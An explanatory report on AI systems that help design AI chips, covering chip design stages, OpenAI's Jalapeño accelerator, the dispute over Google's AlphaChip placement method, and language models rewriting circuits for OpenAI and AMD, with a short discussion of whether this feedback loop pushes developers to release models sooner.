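# AI systems that improve the hardware they run on, and the commercial pressure to develop AI faster

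## How AI chips are designed, and the argument that AI speeds up its own hardware

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialised chips, and engineers now use AI models to help design those chips, write the low-level code that runs on them and manage the data centres that house them. Better hardware lets a company train stronger models, or serve its existing ones to more people at lower cost. If the stronger models then improve the hardware again, the cycle is a hardware feedback loop. OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, described such a cycle when it announced its first chip, Jalapeño, saying that the models that answer its users' questions were also helping to improve the machines for future models. People often further claim that the loop rewards whoever moves first and so pushes rival developers to release their models sooner. Whether it does depends on largely separate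 facts about chips, research, money and rivalry.

AI chips, called accelerators, are built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators are called GPUs, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. Accelerators handle both training, which builds a model from data, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. A kernel is a short program that carries out one heavy operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. The same chip can run fast or slowly depending on how well its kernels are written.

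### From a list of targets to working silicon

A new chip starts as a set of targets for power, performance and area (PPA). Area matters because a larger piece of silicon costs more to make. The three targets conflict at every level of the design. A stronger transistor, for instance, can drive its signal to more places but also leaks more power. In *The EDA Primer*, Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) divide the path from these targets to volume production into thirteen steps, but they warn that in practice the steps overlap and work repeatedly returns to earlier ones.

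Architects make the main design decisions, such as how many arithmetic units the chip has, how much memory sits beside them, and how wide the connections are. They produce block diagrams and a rough map of the die, the piece of silicon. Engineers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuits do in each clock cycle, in a language such as SystemVerilog. Wong and colleagues put the custom share of this code at 20 to 30% in most modern designs. The company licenses the rest from suppliers as ready-made blocks.

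Verification, the attempt to show that the RTL does what the architects intended, runs alongside the design work. Engineers simulate the design on millions of random legal inputs and compare the outputs with those of a reference model. For selected blocks they use formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every possible input, though the proof software works poorly on wide arithmetic circuits. Estimates of how much work verification takes depend on what people count. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites 60 to 70% of development cost and schedule. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people in the industry, found that verification took roughly half of project time and that most projects were running late. By either estimate, an AI that only wrote RTL faster would not reduce the time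 spent on verification, which is a bigger job than writing the RTL.

Once the tests reach their coverage targets, the team freezes the RTL. Logic synthesis then turns the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections. Each gate comes from a library of standard cells that fit the factory's process. In physical design, engineers use software to decide where the large blocks sit (floorplanning), where millions of small cells go (placement) and how the wires run between them (routing). They check the result against the factory's geometric rules, whose manual can exceed 1,000 pages, and confirm that every signal arrives on time. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, dominate the market for the software used in all this work, known as electronic design automation (EDA) tools. The finished design is one very large file that describes every shape on every layer of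 the chip. Sending it to the factory is called the tape-out, a name from the days of magnetic tape.

All the work up to tape-out is digital, so AI can take part in it, but different stages suit different kinds of AI. As *LLMs in Digital EDA* (2026) points out, the early stages consist of structured text, which language models handle well, while the later ones involve geometry and physics, where approximate answers are not acceptable. A small change in the code can have large and unpredictable effects on PPA, so a model given only the code cannot easily predict whether its edits will improve the chip.

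After tape-out, the work becomes physical and harder to speed up. Wong and colleagues give eight to twelve weeks from tape-out to the first silicon, and three to four months for wafers to pass through the factory; a customer can pay for priority and save several weeks. Technicians package the die, often together with other dies in modern accelerators. During bring-up, engineers then power up the chip, look for faults and run it hot, typically for 72 to 168 hours, to screen out parts that would fail early. Software teams write drivers and firmware months ahead, on emulators that imitate the unfinished chip.

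The first version of a chip is rarely good enough to sell. According to Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), an article on the same survey, only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported success with first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens EDA does not claim to know why. The other projects have to correct the design and tape out again. Each round can add months to the schedule and require a new set of masks, the stencils for printing the circuit, which costs tens of millions of dollars. Once a version works, the chips still have to be mounted on boards, assembled into racks and installed in a data centre.

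*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives the timeline of an accelerator that was developed very quickly. OpenAI began hiring the team in mid-2024 and taped out the chip in November 2025, about 16 months later. (OpenAI counts nine months, starting from initial design.) By late August 2026 its engineers had had chips for about three months, which implies that the first samples arrived about six months after tape-out, more than double the usual time. Volume production should ramp up during 2027. The whole process, from hiring to volume production, therefore takes about three years. An AI that halved the 16 months before tape-out would shorten it by eight months, less than a quarter.

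### Performance per watt, and where more computing comes from

Comparing chips by performance per watt, the useful work a chip does for each unit of power, can give a very different result from comparing them by performance per chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, on Jalapeño at 85,448 tokens (fragments of text) a second for each kilowatt of rated chip power, against 44,960 for Nvidia's GB200, an accelerator that is no longer Nvidia's newest. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts and the GB200 at 1,200, so one Jalapeño handles about 59,800 tokens a second and one GB200 about 54,000. Jalapeño's lead is therefore 90% per watt but 11% per chip.

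Which of the two numbers matters depends on whether electricity or chips are scarcer. With one megawatt for accelerators, an operator can run about 1,430 of the 700-watt chips, which produce 85 million tokens a second, or about 830 of the 1,200-watt chips, which produce 45 million. An operator with plenty of electricity but too few chips gains only the 11%. Shan and colleagues describe OpenAI as short of data-centre power, not of money or floor space, so the larger number applies to OpenAI.

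Developers can get more computing power by using better chips, getting more work out of the chips they have, or installing more chips, and recent growth combines all three. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, shows chip performance per dollar rising by 49% a year since 2023 and the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing the second rate by the first suggests that spending on chips grew about 1.7-fold a year, so somewhat more than half of the growth came from higher spending and the rest from better performance per dollar. This estimate is rough because the periods do not quite match. The split was similar for the largest supercomputers in earlier years. *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* (PYMNTS, 2025), which reports on an Epoch AI paper, gives annual growth since 2019 of 1.6-fold in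 both the number of chips per supercomputer and the performance of each chip.

How much better one AI chip is than another depends on the task. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the peak arithmetic capacity of the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Its capacity to run AI agents, which keep very long texts in memory while they work, grew 4.6-fold, because newer chips also have more and faster memory. The larger figure is an estimate of what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput, according to a Russian-language account of the work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Better kernels and scheduling could presumably recover some of that shortfall on chips already in use.

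The three routes also differ in how soon AI's help takes effect. A faster kernel can go into service as soon as it passes its tests. An improved circuit must first go through tape-out, manufacturing and bring-up. Adding more chips requires money, factory capacity and data centres to house them, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. AI design tools do little to speed up this last route directly.

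### An argument in four premises

The claim that AI's work on its own hardware leads to earlier model releases needs four things to be true:

1. AI improves the hardware that AI runs on.
2. The improvement speeds up AI progress.
3. Faster progress rewards the developers who move fast.
4. Rivalry turns that reward into earlier releases.

OpenAI has publicly endorsed most of this. It describes a flywheel in which efficient infrastructure leads to better models, better models bring in customers and revenue, and the revenue pays for the next infrastructure. Its account does not extend to release dates. Speed is clearly valuable to chip companies. Wong and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs billions of dollars and that a chip one year late may have no market left. Those estimates are about companies that sell chips, and a model developer could be in a different position.

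AI can improve a chip without noticeably speeding up AI research. Suppose a hypothetical developer called Larch has a model that redesigns the multiplier circuits in its chips and makes the circuits 20% faster. If those circuits account for only a tenth of the time a training run takes, the run gets less than 2% faster, and nobody at Larch notices any change in the pace of research.

If the 20% applies to the whole chip, Larch's researchers can run a fifth more experiments and finish their next model a month early, so AI progress speeds up. But Larch may still earn nothing from this. If the manufacturer sells the same design to everyone, Larch's rivals also gain a month, they all cut their prices, and the benefit goes to customers. To profit from the speed, Larch needs something its rivals lack, such as exclusive use of the chip.

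With that in place, the spare month is worth a lot of money, but the release date still need not change. Larch can spend the month on safety testing and still release first if its nearest rival is a year behind, but it probably will not do so if the rival is only two weeks behind. The decision then depends on how far behind the nearest competitor is, and we can learn very little about that from the quality of the chip.

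Two developers with identical, ordinary chips may still hurry each other because each fears that the other will launch first, so an early release does not prove that AI-designed hardware made it possible. Similarly, AI design tools may or may not contribute to a faster chip schedule. Google used to release a new TPU every two years and has now released two in one year, but Peddie's *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* links the change to demand for AI infrastructure.

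### A tool for engineers, or a closed loop

None of the four premises requires AI to design chips alone, and at present it does not. People still choose the architecture and decide what the chip is for. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* describes two generations of software. With the AI-enhanced EDA tools of the early 2020s, engineers fixed a design's goals and limits, and the software searched for a better placement or routing. Newer systems write RTL, run the EDA tools themselves, read the reports, and revise the design until it reaches a target. *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) reports that by July 2026 all three leading EDA companies were offering agents meant to work unsupervised for long stretches. Synopsys claimed up to a 50-fold cut in the time to validated RTL, but this is the vendor's own figure and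 covers only one part of the design process.

In a closed loop, an AI would decide what chip its successor needs and carry the design through to tape-out, and the successor would then do the same, all without an engineer's involvement. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, since designing machines is itself intellectual work, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His essay was published as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). More recent writers, including Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguish feedback through software from feedback through chip technology and chip production.

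Using AI as a design tool differs from a closed loop mostly in pace. When AI is a tool, engineers' decisions set the speed, and gains arrive once per chip generation. Closing the loop would remove the delay from engineers' decisions, but chips would still take time to manufacture. If the first samples arrive six months after tape-out, as seems to have happened with Jalapeño, even an AI that designed a flawless chip in an afternoon could complete only about two rounds a year, and fewer if each round had to wait for chips in volume. A loop in which AI improved kernels instead of chips would avoid this wait.

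## Reinforcement learning for chip layout and the dispute over AlphaChip

One of the earliest uses of AI to design AI chips was in floorplanning, which means deciding where to put the large components of a circuit. In 2020 researchers at Google introduced a program, later named AlphaChip, that learns to do this by trial and error. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its TPU chips. Specialists still disagree about whether older software does the job better.

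### Floorplanning as a search problem

Engineers divide an accelerator into dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and arithmetic units, and lay out each one separately. A block contains up to a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made components, usually memory, and millions of standard cells. The layout determines the length of the connections between them. Macros are harder to place than cells, which are so small that software can treat them as points. A badly placed macro obstructs everything around it.

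A chip has too many possible layouts to try them all. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021), the *Nature* paper that made the method famous, estimates that 1,000 clusters of components can be arranged on a grid of 1,000 cells in more than 10^2,500 ways, compared with about 10^360 for Go. Even much smaller problems are too large to search exhaustively. Twenty macros can be arranged on a grid of 30 by 30 cells in about 10^59 ways, if we ignore overlaps. A computer that checked a billion billion layouts a second would need about 10^41 seconds to try them all, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. In practice, EDA tools can take up to 72 hours to evaluate a single layout properly.

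Engineers therefore use methods that look at only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, starts with a layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the changes that help and, especially early on, some that hurt, to avoid getting stuck with a layout that no single change can improve. Analytical programs such as RePlAce, from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), treat components as electric charges that repel one another, and move them all at once. According to Mirhoseini and colleagues, people still had to spend months adjusting the results by hand.

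### How AlphaChip places macros

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. It works on one block at a time:

1. Software groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block's area into a grid.
2. It sorts the macros by size and starts with the largest, so that no big macro is left without a space.
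3. For each macro, a neural network assigns a probability to every grid cell. The program rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area more than 60% full, and draws one of the remaining cells.
4. After the last macro, a simple simulation places the clusters of standard cells. It treats connections as springs that pull components together, and pushes overlapping components apart.
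5. The program computes the reward for the finished layout. The training algorithm then makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely, and the program starts again with an empty grid.

To represent which components belong together, the first part of the network is a graph neural network, which treats macros and clusters as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Each node starts as a list of numbers describing its type, size and position. In every round, the network computes new numbers for each edge from the two nodes it joins, and then new numbers for each node from the average of its edges. After a few rounds, the numbers for a macro also reflect its neighbours and their neighbours. Because the same calculation works on any netlist, the network can apply what it learned on one block to another.

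Google's researchers trained this part first, by having it predict the reward of 10,000 finished layouts. These were 2,000 layouts of each of five accelerator blocks, according to *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), the preprint of the *Nature* paper. The whole program then practised on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, a stage known as pre-training, and afterwards spent up to six hours on each new block.

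AlphaChip only moves components. It leaves the circuit's logic alone, unlike AlphaEvolve, a later Google system that rewrote part of a TPU circuit.

### The reward for two toy layouts

The true goal is a chip with good power, performance and area, but the program needs tens of thousands of practice layouts and cannot wait hours for each result. Its reward is a quick substitute:

R = −(wire length) − λ × (congestion) − γ × (density)

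Congestion measures how much of the space for wires is in use in the most crowded tenth of the grid, and density measures how full the cells are. In the *Nature* paper, both weights, λ and γ, are 0.01. For the length of a connection, the program draws the smallest rectangle around the components it joins and adds the rectangle's width and height:

length = (max x − min x + 1) + (max y − min y + 1)

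Suppose a 10-by-10 grid has three macros, A, B and C, with one connection from A to B and one from B to C. A compact layout puts them at (4,5), (5,5) and (5,6). Each connection has length 2 + 1 = 3, for a total of 6. A spread-out layout puts them at (2,5), (5,5) and (5,8). Each connection has length 5, for a total of 10. Dividing these totals by the longest possible total, 40, gives 0.15 and 0.25. Suppose also that the compact layout is more crowded, with the invented values below.

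| Layout | Wire length | Congestion | Density | R with weights of 0.01 | R with weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.165 | −0.90 |
| Spread out | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.259 | −0.70 |

The compact layout scores better with the weights from the *Nature* paper, which make wire length dominate, but the spread-out layout scores better with weights of 0.5. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), a UCSD study expanded in 2025, tested Google's open-source code with weights of 0.5, partly on the advice of Google engineers.

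### Google's results, and why shorter wires do not mean a faster chip

In *Nature*, Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip with Google's human designers on five TPU blocks and called its layouts superior or comparable on all key measures. The individual results are mixed. The longest delay past a signal's deadline was shorter in AlphaChip's layouts on all five blocks, but the sum of all such delays was larger on three. AlphaChip's layouts used 12% less power on one block, and between 4% less and 2% more on the others.

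Google then used the program for more of each new chip. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, a reply to their critics, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks in TPU v5e (taped out in August 2020), 15 in v5p (September 2021) and 25 in Trillium (October 2022). Its layouts had 3.2% less wire than those by Google's design team on v5e and 6.2% less on Trillium, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*. Google also used seven AlphaChip layouts in its Axion processors, and the chip company MediaTek extended the method for its own chips.

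Less wire generally saves power and leaves more room for routing, but it does not necessarily make the chip faster, because the slowest signal path limits the clock speed. If a program shortens 999 of a block's 1,000 signal paths and leaves the slowest one unchanged, the total wire length falls, but the clock cannot run faster.

Cheng and colleagues compared the rewards of 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, an open-source processor, with the results after full routing. On a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated, the reward had a correlation of 0.40 with wire length, 0.32 with power and only 0.05 with the worst timing violation. In one of their tests, a human expert's layout had 40% more wire than a layout from Cadence's commercial tool, but its worst signal was 104 picoseconds late, compared with 124 for the Cadence layout. Goldie and colleagues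 replied to an earlier version of this analysis that machine learning often uses goals that correlate only weakly with the desired result, as when language models learn by guessing the next word.

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* credits AlphaChip with faster design and "higher-performance chips" but gives no figure for the speed or power of a whole TPU. We therefore cannot tell how much computing power Google gained from AlphaChip.

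### How the dispute unfolded

The first criticism came from inside Google, where a second team wrote a paper in 2022 reporting that a better version of simulated annealing beat AlphaChip. Google did not allow the team to publish it. According to Goldie and colleagues, an internal committee had found that the experiments did not support the conclusions. Google also fired a researcher who had alleged fraud, and he sued. Goldie and colleagues cite a court declaration that he had told a Google investigator he had no evidence for his suspicion.

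In 2023 Cheng, Kahng and colleagues presented the first version of their assessment at ISPD, a conference on the physical design of chips. Google had released most but not all of its code, so they rebuilt the missing parts. Simulated annealing, human designers and Cadence's tool all did better than AlphaChip in their tests. In *The False Dawn*, Igor Markov (2023), a specialist in chip layout, combined these results with those of the second Google team and concluded that AlphaChip was both worse and slower than existing methods. Goldie and colleagues object that Markov was an author of the unpublished Google paper and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that he disclosed neither.

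*Nature* added a note in September 2023 warning readers that people had questioned the paper's claims. A favourable commentary in the same issue as the paper was retracted by its author. A year later *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by the paper's authors, who also released a pre-trained version of AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor as writing that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, argues that the addendum resolved none of the major concerns. *That Chip Has Sailed* appeared in November 2024. In December 2025 a peer-reviewed journal accepted the updated UCSD study, which was designed to address Google's objections.

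### The main points of disagreement

Goldie and colleagues' main objection to the 2023 test is that it left out pre-training. They compare this to judging AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had never seen a game. They say that on Ariane, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. Markov answers that Google's own instructions described pre-training as unnecessary for reproducing the results, and that Google had not released a pre-trained network at the time. He also objects that the "under six hours" in the *Nature* paper excludes 48 hours of pre-training, and that outsiders cannot check whether the blocks used for pre-training resembled the test blocks. Goldie and colleagues say they kept the two sets separate.

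For the update, Cheng and colleagues used Google's pre-trained network. On three versions of Ariane, it took about as long as an untrained network to reach a good layout. But it helped on a design with 532 macros, where the untrained network never found a good layout.

The two sides also disagree about the amount of computing used. In 2023 the UCSD group generated practice layouts with 26 parallel processes and trained on 8 GPUs, while Google had used 512 processes and 16 GPUs. Goldie and colleagues add that the group stopped training too early. In the update, the group used 256 processes and doubled the length of training. It kept the 8 GPUs because a later paper by Google researchers had recommended that setup. Critics consider AlphaChip wasteful. On BlackParrot, a larger open-source processor, the pre-trained version used about 21,500 CPU-hours (counting one GPU as ten CPUs), simulated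 annealing about 900 and Cadence's tool fewer than three.

Another charge, made by Markov, is that the *Nature* paper concealed a step in Google's method. Before AlphaChip began, commercial software gave every component a rough position, and Google used these positions to group the standard cells. Markov says that this step improved key results by 7 to 10% in the 2023 test. Goldie and colleagues reply that the program never receives the positions. When they left the positions out on one TPU block, wire length changed by less than 1%. The updated UCSD study found much the same results with and without the rough positions, which supports Google on this point.

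Markov's most important charge, in my reading of the evidence a stronger one than the starting positions, is that AlphaChip had beaten weak opponents.

Google's comparison used a version of simulated annealing that could make fewer kinds of changes than a good version, and it ran RePlAce on clusters of cells, which RePlAce was not built to handle. The paper also left out commercial tools. In response, Goldie and colleagues cite a blind test from May 2020, in which Google's engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. Vendors' licences prohibit public comparisons, so outsiders cannot check this result.

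### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Goldie and colleagues had also criticised the 2023 test for using old manufacturing processes. The update therefore adds an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, so that it tests three designs in each of three processes. Simulated annealing had the best reward score in six of the nine cases and AlphaChip in three. Simulated annealing also produced shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases, though AlphaChip had the smaller total delay in most. Cadence's tool produced the shortest wires in eight. On the two larger designs, human experts generally beat AlphaChip.

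These results are public and anyone with the right software licences can check them, which is a considerable advantage over Google's. But the UCSD group is not neutral, since Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce, one of the programs Google claimed to have beaten. Outside researchers have replicated the group's simulated annealing results, but not its AlphaChip runs. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* claims from outside Google. Google provided no benchmark results when a reporter asked for them in 2024, according to *Updates Spark Uproar* in *Communications of the ACM*.

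Work from 2026 has not settled the dispute. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for learning too little from each practice layout, and proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts instead of using a fixed formula. The trading firm Hudson River Trading and the start-up Partcl held an open contest in macro placement. The winning team's account, naveenvenkat's *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*, reports an average score of 0.9507, where lower is better. The organisers scored entries with a quick proxy of the same general kind as AlphaChip's reward, so even a clear winner might not produce the fastest chips.

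Google's results and the critics' could both be right, because they come from different circuits. AlphaChip may work better on TPU blocks, which it trained on, than on public designs. Markov suggests that Google may have used it on unimportant blocks out of loyalty to its own product. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a project worth billions of dollars, and say that they worked for a long time to win the TPU team's trust. The rise from 10 blocks to 25 suggests that the team found the layouts useful, but it does not show that a commercial tool would have done worse. That is the comparison that matters for a hardware feedback loop, because AI added little to the TPU if ordinary software could have produced equally good layouts in minutes.

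### The same idea in commercial design tools

Synopsys and Cadence sell optimisers that apply reinforcement learning to a larger part of the design process than AlphaChip does. Synopsys announced DSO.ai in March 2020, and Cadence followed with Cerebrus in 2021. These products mainly choose settings for each company's existing EDA tools, such as how tightly to pack the cells or how much weight to give timing relative to power, whereas AlphaChip chooses positions for macros. The optimiser runs the tools, reads the resulting power, performance and area, and uses what it has learned to pick the next settings.

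Trying every combination is again impractical, because twenty settings with five options each allow about 95 trillion combinations and a single run can take many hours. The optimiser therefore runs many trials in parallel and drops unpromising ones. It learns from the tools' own measurements, so it largely avoids AlphaChip's problem of a reward only weakly related to timing, but it cannot run nearly as many trials.

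Goldie and colleagues list Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's reinforcement learning work among the projects AlphaChip inspired, although Synopsys announced DSO.ai a month before Google's preprint appeared. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded their own chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence. Any chip company can buy the Synopsys and Cadence products, and AlphaChip's code is largely open, so using them gives a developer little advantage over rivals that do the same.

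## Language models that rewrite circuits in commercial chips

Engineers write a circuit's logic as text, so language models can change it, whereas AlphaChip and the commercial optimisers leave it as written. In November 2026 OpenAI described how its models had changed the logic of its own chip, Jalapeño, and of unreleased AMD processors. Most of the reported savings are between 10 and 15% of a circuit or unit, probably a few per cent of a whole chip.

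### How a model improves a circuit

The work is a cycle of rewriting and checking:

1. The model reads the RTL code of one block, along with reports on its size and its slowest signal path.
2. It writes a new version that should do the same job.
3. A verification tool compares the two versions. If their results ever differ, the model has to try again.
4. A synthesis tool turns the new version into logic gates and estimates its power, performance and area (PPA).
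5. If the estimate is better, the new version replaces the old one and the cycle starts again.

In the work for AMD, OpenAI's model used Synopsys tools for both the comparison and the estimates. A faulty rewrite therefore wastes some computing time but does not get into the chip, as long as the check is sound.

One of OpenAI's examples is a multiplier in Jalapeño. The redesigned version has about 15% less cell area and delivers its answer after one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI does not show the circuit, but a simplified example illustrates how one change can reduce both the area and the number of cycles.

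A multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. It forms one row for each binary digit of the second number and adds up the rows. Suppose the clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and the circuit needs 700 picoseconds to form the rows and add most of them, then another 600 to finish the sum. The total of 1,300 picoseconds is longer than the time between ticks, so the engineers put a line of registers (one-bit memories) between the two steps. The registers hold the unfinished sum until the next tick.

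A model could rewrite the first half to produce fewer rows. To multiply 13 by 7, which is 111 in binary, the original circuit adds three rows: 13 + 26 + 52 = 91. But 7 is 8 − 1, so two rows are enough: 104 − 13 = 91. Multipliers that use this trick throughout need about half as many rows, and so fewer adders and less time. If the total delay falls to 950 picoseconds, the answer is ready within one tick, so the model can also remove the registers in the middle, which saves more area. Engineers have known this trick since the 1950s and would already use it in a well-optimised chip, so a model has to find less obvious changes.

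Synthesis software also simplifies circuits, but it mostly keeps the structure in the code, including the position of the registers, whereas a language model can change that structure.

A rewritten circuit can be difficult to check. An 8-bit multiplier has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and a simulator can try them all. A 32-bit multiplier has 1.8 × 10^19, and trying them all would take 585 years at a billion pairs a second. For larger circuits, engineers use equivalence checkers, which try to prove that two versions always agree. Like other formal verification tools, these work poorly for arithmetic on long numbers, though AI chips do much of their arithmetic on short ones, some only four bits long. If the new circuit takes one cycle instead of two, engineers also have to adapt the circuits around it, because its answer arrives a cycle earlier.

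### Savings in Jalapeño's arithmetic units

OpenAI began using a small language model, o3-mini, on the Jalapeño chip in early 2025, and says that even this model found worthwhile improvements. In the chip's vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, the models reworked adders, multipliers and the circuits that convert between number formats. They also found hardware that several operations could share. In the matrix unit, they redesigned adders, multipliers and the circuits that multiply pairs of short numbers and sum the results. One adder shrank by about 15% while still taking two cycles. The design team estimates that the models' changes together cut the area of standard cells by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit.

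The first of these figures has changed. In August 2026 Shan and colleagues reported OpenAI's claim as 8% for the vector unit and 10% for the matrix unit, and OpenAI has not explained the difference. OpenAI calls the changes "silicon proven". Tests on finished chips can confirm that the circuits work, but the estimate of the saving comes from comparing two designs in software.

Gains in single circuits can be much larger than gains in a whole unit. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), OpenAI presented a slide at the Hot Chips industry conference showing a 56% improvement in a circuit that multiplies numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI. The slide showed a 10% improvement in the matrix unit as a whole.

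The saving for the whole chip is smaller again, and depends on how much of the chip the two units occupy. OpenAI does not say, so the shares in the following estimate are assumptions. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the main die at about 840 square millimetres, judging from a photograph. Suppose that, before the changes, the vector unit's cells would have taken up 10% of such a die and the matrix unit's cells 30%:

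- The vector unit saves 13% of 84 square millimetres, or about 11, which is 1.3% of the die.
- The matrix unit saves 10% of 252 square millimetres, or about 25, which is 3% of the die.

Together the models would have freed 4.3% of the die. If the vector unit took up 20% of the die, its saving would be 2.6% of the die instead of 1.3%.

A design team can also fill the free space with more arithmetic units. OpenAI appears to have done so, since it says the optimised circuits let it fit more computing performance into the chip. Under the same assumptions, units that would have needed 336 square millimetres now need 300, so the original space holds 12% more of them. The extra units help most while the chip reads a user's prompt. They help less when it generates the answer, because its speed then depends more on how fast it can fetch data from memory.

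### AMD's processors

AMD's circuits are a harder test than Jalapeño's because AMD's engineers had already optimised them heavily. OpenAI reports PPA improvements of up to 14% in AMD's flagship GPU designs. The model rewrote circuits that calculate, control operations or move data. OpenAI calls the result "roughly a year of progress" in less than five months. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacturing, and others into the files for future versions. It also confirmed single-digit percentage gains in important blocks of its next flagship CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor.

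The 14% figure is hard to interpret. "Up to" means it is the best result, not the average. PPA combines three quantities, and OpenAI does not say how it turned them into one number. A 14% gain could mean a block that is 14% smaller at the same speed and power or, if OpenAI multiplied the three together, an improvement of about 4.5% in each. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips*, a German report on the work, warns against reading the figure as 14% more computing power for the whole GPU.

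The "year of progress" has a similar problem. It implies that the work went at least 2.4 times as fast as usual, but OpenAI does not say how much circuit optimisation normally achieves in a year. Asianet Newsable's *Why Is AMD Stock Rising Overnight?* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as calling it "an additional year", which suggests that it came on top of what AMD's engineers were achieving anyway. OpenAI has also not said whether it used its ordinary GPT models or modified versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*.

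OpenAI also has a financial interest in good news about AMD. A supply deal announced in October 2025 lets OpenAI acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, partly depending on AMD's share price (OpenAI, 2025). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, publicly praised the results, but AMD benefits from them too. The strongest evidence is probably that AMD used the changes in a chip it sent to the factory. A faulty circuit could force another tape-out, so AMD had good reason to check the rewrites carefully.

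### A test on two small processors

The Jalapeño and AMD projects involved different circuits and engineers, so they do not show whether newer models are better at chip design than older ones. To find out, OpenAI tested five of its models on two open-source processor cores. PicoRV32 is a very compact core for reprogrammable chips, and Ibex is part of a security chip called OpenTitan. Both cores are far smaller than an AI accelerator.

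In the first task, each model received the code for a core and had to increase the core's throughput, the number of instructions it completes per second. This equals the number of instructions per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second, and raising one often lowers the other. For example, a core that completes 0.5 instructions per cycle at 400 megahertz completes 200 million per second. A redesign that completes 0.8 per cycle but can only run at 300 megahertz completes 240 million per second, which is 20% more.

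OpenAI simulated every design to check its outputs. A design scored zero if it failed a check or took up more than 16 times the area of the original core. For the others, OpenAI averaged the instructions per cycle on programs that the models had not seen and multiplied the average by the highest clock speed that Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, estimated for the design. The best throughput observed for a core counted as 1.0. Each model's score was its average over all runs, including failures, so a higher score can mean faster designs, fewer failures or both.

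With about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both cores, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol on both. This matters because the feedback loop requires better models to also be better at improving hardware. But the test placed almost no limit on area, so a core twice as fast and fifteen times as large would have scored well, even though few companies would build it.

In the second task, the models received only written requirements and templates for connecting the core to the rest of the system. The core's internal structure was up to them, including the paths that data takes and the stages that each instruction passes through. All five models scored higher on this task than on improving the existing code at the same budget, and this was true of both cores. OpenAI graded 9,881 runs across all tasks and budgets.

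OpenAI's explanation for why the models did better at designing cores than at editing existing ones is that the written requirements let them omit features of the original cores, such as extra instructions and the counters that record how a program performs. These features take up space and can slow a core down, and they did little for the test programs. OpenAI suggests that a more realistic test would require them, limit the area more tightly and check timing after the tools have laid out the circuit.

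### Nine months or sixteen

Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which OpenAI believes is a record for an advanced high-performance chip. OpenAI attributes the speed to designing the hardware and software together, the expertise of its partner Broadcom, and its own AI models.

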